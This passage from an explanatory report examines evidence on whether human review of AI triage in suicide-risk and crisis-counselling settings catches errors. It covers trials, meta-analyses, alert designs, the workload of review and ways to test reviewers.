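Some trials found little harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 AI-assisted readings by pathologists. The assistance corrected 477 wrong diagnoses, and only 12 readings met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. The model's developers ran this trial, and the model was wrong in only 120 readings, so the pathologists had few errors to adopt. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, physicians' notes showed no detectable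 sign of copying from the chatbot's assessments. Neither trial planted errors to see whether the doctors would catch them.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most of the randomised evidence comes from written cases or structured tasks. That evidence applies more to a nurse reading a screen full of messages than to one on the phone to Marian.

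### Whether two are better than one

The case for human approval depends partly on whether a person and a program together make fewer mistakes than the program alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments that measured humans alone, AI alone and both together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. The combinations did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of humans or AI alone (*g* = −0.23).

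The losses came in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as they do when approving a triage rating. They also depended on whether the person or the software was better at the task. In one of the experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the software 73%, and together they reached 90%. With the same design, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and the software 73%, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are better at a task than the software also know better when to overrule it.

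Most of those experiments predate the current chatbots, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find newer experiments with generative AI and extract results from 420 papers. Again, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from the small share of experiments that also tested the AI alone, and the team checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

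A trial of 50 physicians, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, shows that a capable program can fail to help its users. Physicians with a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

These findings do not justify letting software triage alone. They are averages over very different tasks, and nobody has shown that software is better than a nurse who can ask questions. In the newer analysis, combinations of a human and an AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it supports having the software read every message for signs of danger while the nurse phones people, rather than having the nurse approve the software's ratings.

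### A pop-up and an icon

A reviewer also has to notice the advice. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) tested this in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where staff didn't routinely ask every patient about suicide. At check-in, software estimated each patient's risk of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days. It flagged visits where the estimate was at least 2%, which came to 596 of 7,732 visits, or about 8%. The researchers randomly assigned each flagged visit to one of two alerts: a window that popped up on the clinician's screen, or the words "elevated suicide risk score" in a side panel, which the clinician had to notice.

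| | Pop-up | Side panel |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Assessment documented in the notes | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

Walsh and colleagues call this an 18-fold difference, but 18 is an odds ratio. The rates differ about 11-fold, which is still very large. A clinic that relies on a small warning beside Marian's name as its human review should expect most of its staff to miss or ignore the warning.

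Clinicians who saw the pop-up chose not to assess the patient in 58% of visits. When they chose to assess, they documented an assessment only about half the time, so a recorded click on "assess" is weak evidence that anyone asked the patient about suicide.

Pop-ups can also cause alert fatigue, in which people see so many warnings that they start dismissing them unread. The trial barely tested this, because its 71 clinicians saw only 289 pop-ups in six months, or about four each. A triage nurse might see that many in an hour. False alarms probably make fatigue worse. The software's estimates implied that about 19 of the 561 patients would attempt suicide within 30 days, but the researchers found no documented attempts. Some attempts may have gone unrecorded, or the model may have overestimated the risk in these clinics. Either way, clinicians who looked back at their alerts would have found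 none that had clearly been right.

The trial was too small to show whether either alert prevents suicide attempts. Nor could it help patients below the threshold, who got neither.

### Drafts on a live crisis line

*Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) studied human approval of AI-drafted replies on a WhatsApp crisis line in India. From March 2025, the line's counsellors could ask a program for a draft reply, which reached the client only if a counsellor sent it, with or without edits.

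Of 56 counsellors who answered a survey, 98% found the program helpful and 79% said it reduced their stress. Some said it had pointed out details they had missed, such as the absence of a client's husband. Others worried that they would lose skills they would need on phone calls.

It is harder to tell how carefully the counsellors reviewed the drafts. The researchers collected 94,209 messages to analyse edits, but left out 70.5% because the counsellor had either rejected the draft or changed almost nothing. They don't separate these two groups, although rejecting a draft and sending it almost unchanged are opposite kinds of review. In the remaining messages, the most common edit was removing a question, at 55% of the time. This often gave the client more room to talk, but the analysis would count removing a question about safety in the same category.

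Counsellors disagreed about how much the program helped in the most dangerous cases. About 20% said it helped most with suicide or self-harm, and 14% said it helped least there. A counsellor with less than six months' experience said that in high-risk cases she could write a better reply herself than she would get by waiting for the draft. The study didn't measure what happened to clients, so it doesn't show which counsellors were right.

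### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies that let governments use an algorithm as long as a person oversees its decisions. He argues that people can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they tend to accept bad advice and reject good advice. For example, police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were, while American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants and so detained more people. According to Green, explanations don't reliably help, and automation bias persists even after people are trained and told to check the output.

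His second point is that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes a flawed system look safe and lets an agency adopt it with less scrutiny. The requirement also moves the blame from the officials who chose the system to the worker who approved its output. Under SB 903, a clinic could have had a psychologist approve every rating without checking whether she caught any mistakes.

Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should justify that use in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval. If officials trust an algorithm only because they expect staff to overrule it often, he thinks they should improve it or stop using it.

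A defender of approval rules could reply that much of Green's evidence concerns people who only judge an algorithm's output, whereas a nurse who phones Marian can find out more. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

Others defend human involvement for reasons besides accuracy. Pham and her co-authors argue that it may be a lasting requirement in crisis work because clients care who they are talking to. In earlier research on the same line, 21.5% of clients who suspected they were talking to an AI said they preferred a human. This is a good argument for human counsellors, but it does little to support approval rules, because a psychologist who signs off a score in another room doesn't give the client a person to talk to.

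Green says governments shouldn't respond to the failure of oversight by relying on autonomous algorithms, so his argument doesn't support AI-only triage. It supports making a clinic prove that its reviewers catch errors, and the experiments support that requirement. His proposal for public approval fits government agencies better than private clinics, but a licensing board or health regulator could demand the same evidence.

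### The hours that review takes

The crisis service with 10,000 contacts uses software that flags 1,400 people and misses 50 of the 500 in immediate danger. Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes for each contact.

| What staff review | Contacts | Hours | People in danger among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged contacts only | 1,400 | 117 | 450 |
| Flagged contacts and a random 5% of the rest | 1,830 | 153 | About 452 |
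| Everything | 10,000 | 833 | 500 |

Finding the 50 people the software missed takes another 717 hours, or about 14 hours per person, even if the reviewer recognises every case. If she recognises half, it takes about 29 hours for each person she finds.

If the 10,000 contacts arrive over a month, reviewing them all takes about 28 hours a day, so the service needs more than one reviewer on duty around the clock. Most crisis centres already have too few counsellors. They could instead spend the extra 717 hours holding a half-hour conversation with every flagged person.

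Review also causes delay. A reviewer who needs five minutes per contact can handle 12 an hour. If 20 arrive every hour on a Friday evening, the backlog grows by eight an hour, and after five hours a new arrival waits more than three hours for approval. This is a small example of TechNet's bottleneck. If the software chose whom the reviewer saw first, the 50 people it got wrong would be among those who waited longest.

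*Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts* found that the extra work also depends on the alert threshold a service sets, how staff handle repeated alerts about the same patient, and how many of the flagged patients clinicians already know to be at risk.

A crisis line whose counsellors talk to every caller mostly avoids this choice, because the counsellors review each case during the call. The choice is hardest for clinics like Marian's and for chatbot companies, where software may be the only thing that reads what people write.

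### Better ways to organise the review

In one design, the nurse records her own rating before she sees the software's. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions before seeing an AI system's answer and its sources, then keep or change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. But when physicians had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer only 65% of the time. They kept it in 8 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported the wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought no source did. US device law favours software that shows the basis for its advice, but these small numbers suggest that a convincing basis can also mislead.

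*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports another experiment, in which dermatologists' accuracy rose by 3% after correct advice and fell by 7% after wrong advice. The order in which the person and the AI give their opinions may not matter much. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Judging before seeing the AI's advice doesn't stop people from changing a right answer to a wrong one, but it leaves a record of their original answer.

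A clinic can use that record by letting the software raise the nurse's rating but never lower it. Suppose she reads all 10,000 messages, recognises 80% of the people in danger and wrongly rates 10% of the others as urgent. She would miss 100 people on her own, and the software would miss 50. If either can mark a case as urgent and their mistakes are unrelated, together they would miss 10, but false alarms would rise from 950 to about 1,800. In practice they would miss more than 10, because a remark the software rates as harmless may look harmless to her too.

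This design still requires her to read everything. A clinic that can't manage that could have her read a random sample of the unflagged messages. A 5% sample takes about 36 hours and would contain only two or three of the 50 missed people on average, but it helps the clinic estimate how many the software misses. There is about an 8% chance that the sample contains none of them, so a clinic that took one clean sample as proof of safety could be badly wrong.

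Managers could also measure how often reviewers overrule the software, but the right rate depends on which messages the reviewers read. Of the 1,400 flagged people, 950 aren't in immediate danger, so a perfect reviewer would overrule 68% of the flags. The same reviewer would overrule only 50 of the 8,600 low ratings, or 0.6%. A nurse who approved every low rating without reading the message would be right 99.4% of the time but would miss all 50 people who were rated too low.

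A better test is to repeat the experiments on the clinic's own staff. Managers could tell the nurses that they will sometimes add fictional messages with deliberately wrong ratings to the queue, then count how many the nurses catch. The messages would need to be clear cases, because experts often disagree about the rest. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* reports that experts who rated AI replies on mental health disagreed most when users were suicidal or at risk of self-harm. If the nurses approve half of the planted low ratings, the clinic will know that its approval step misses even obvious errors, and it can slow the pace or change the screen before a real patient depends on that step.
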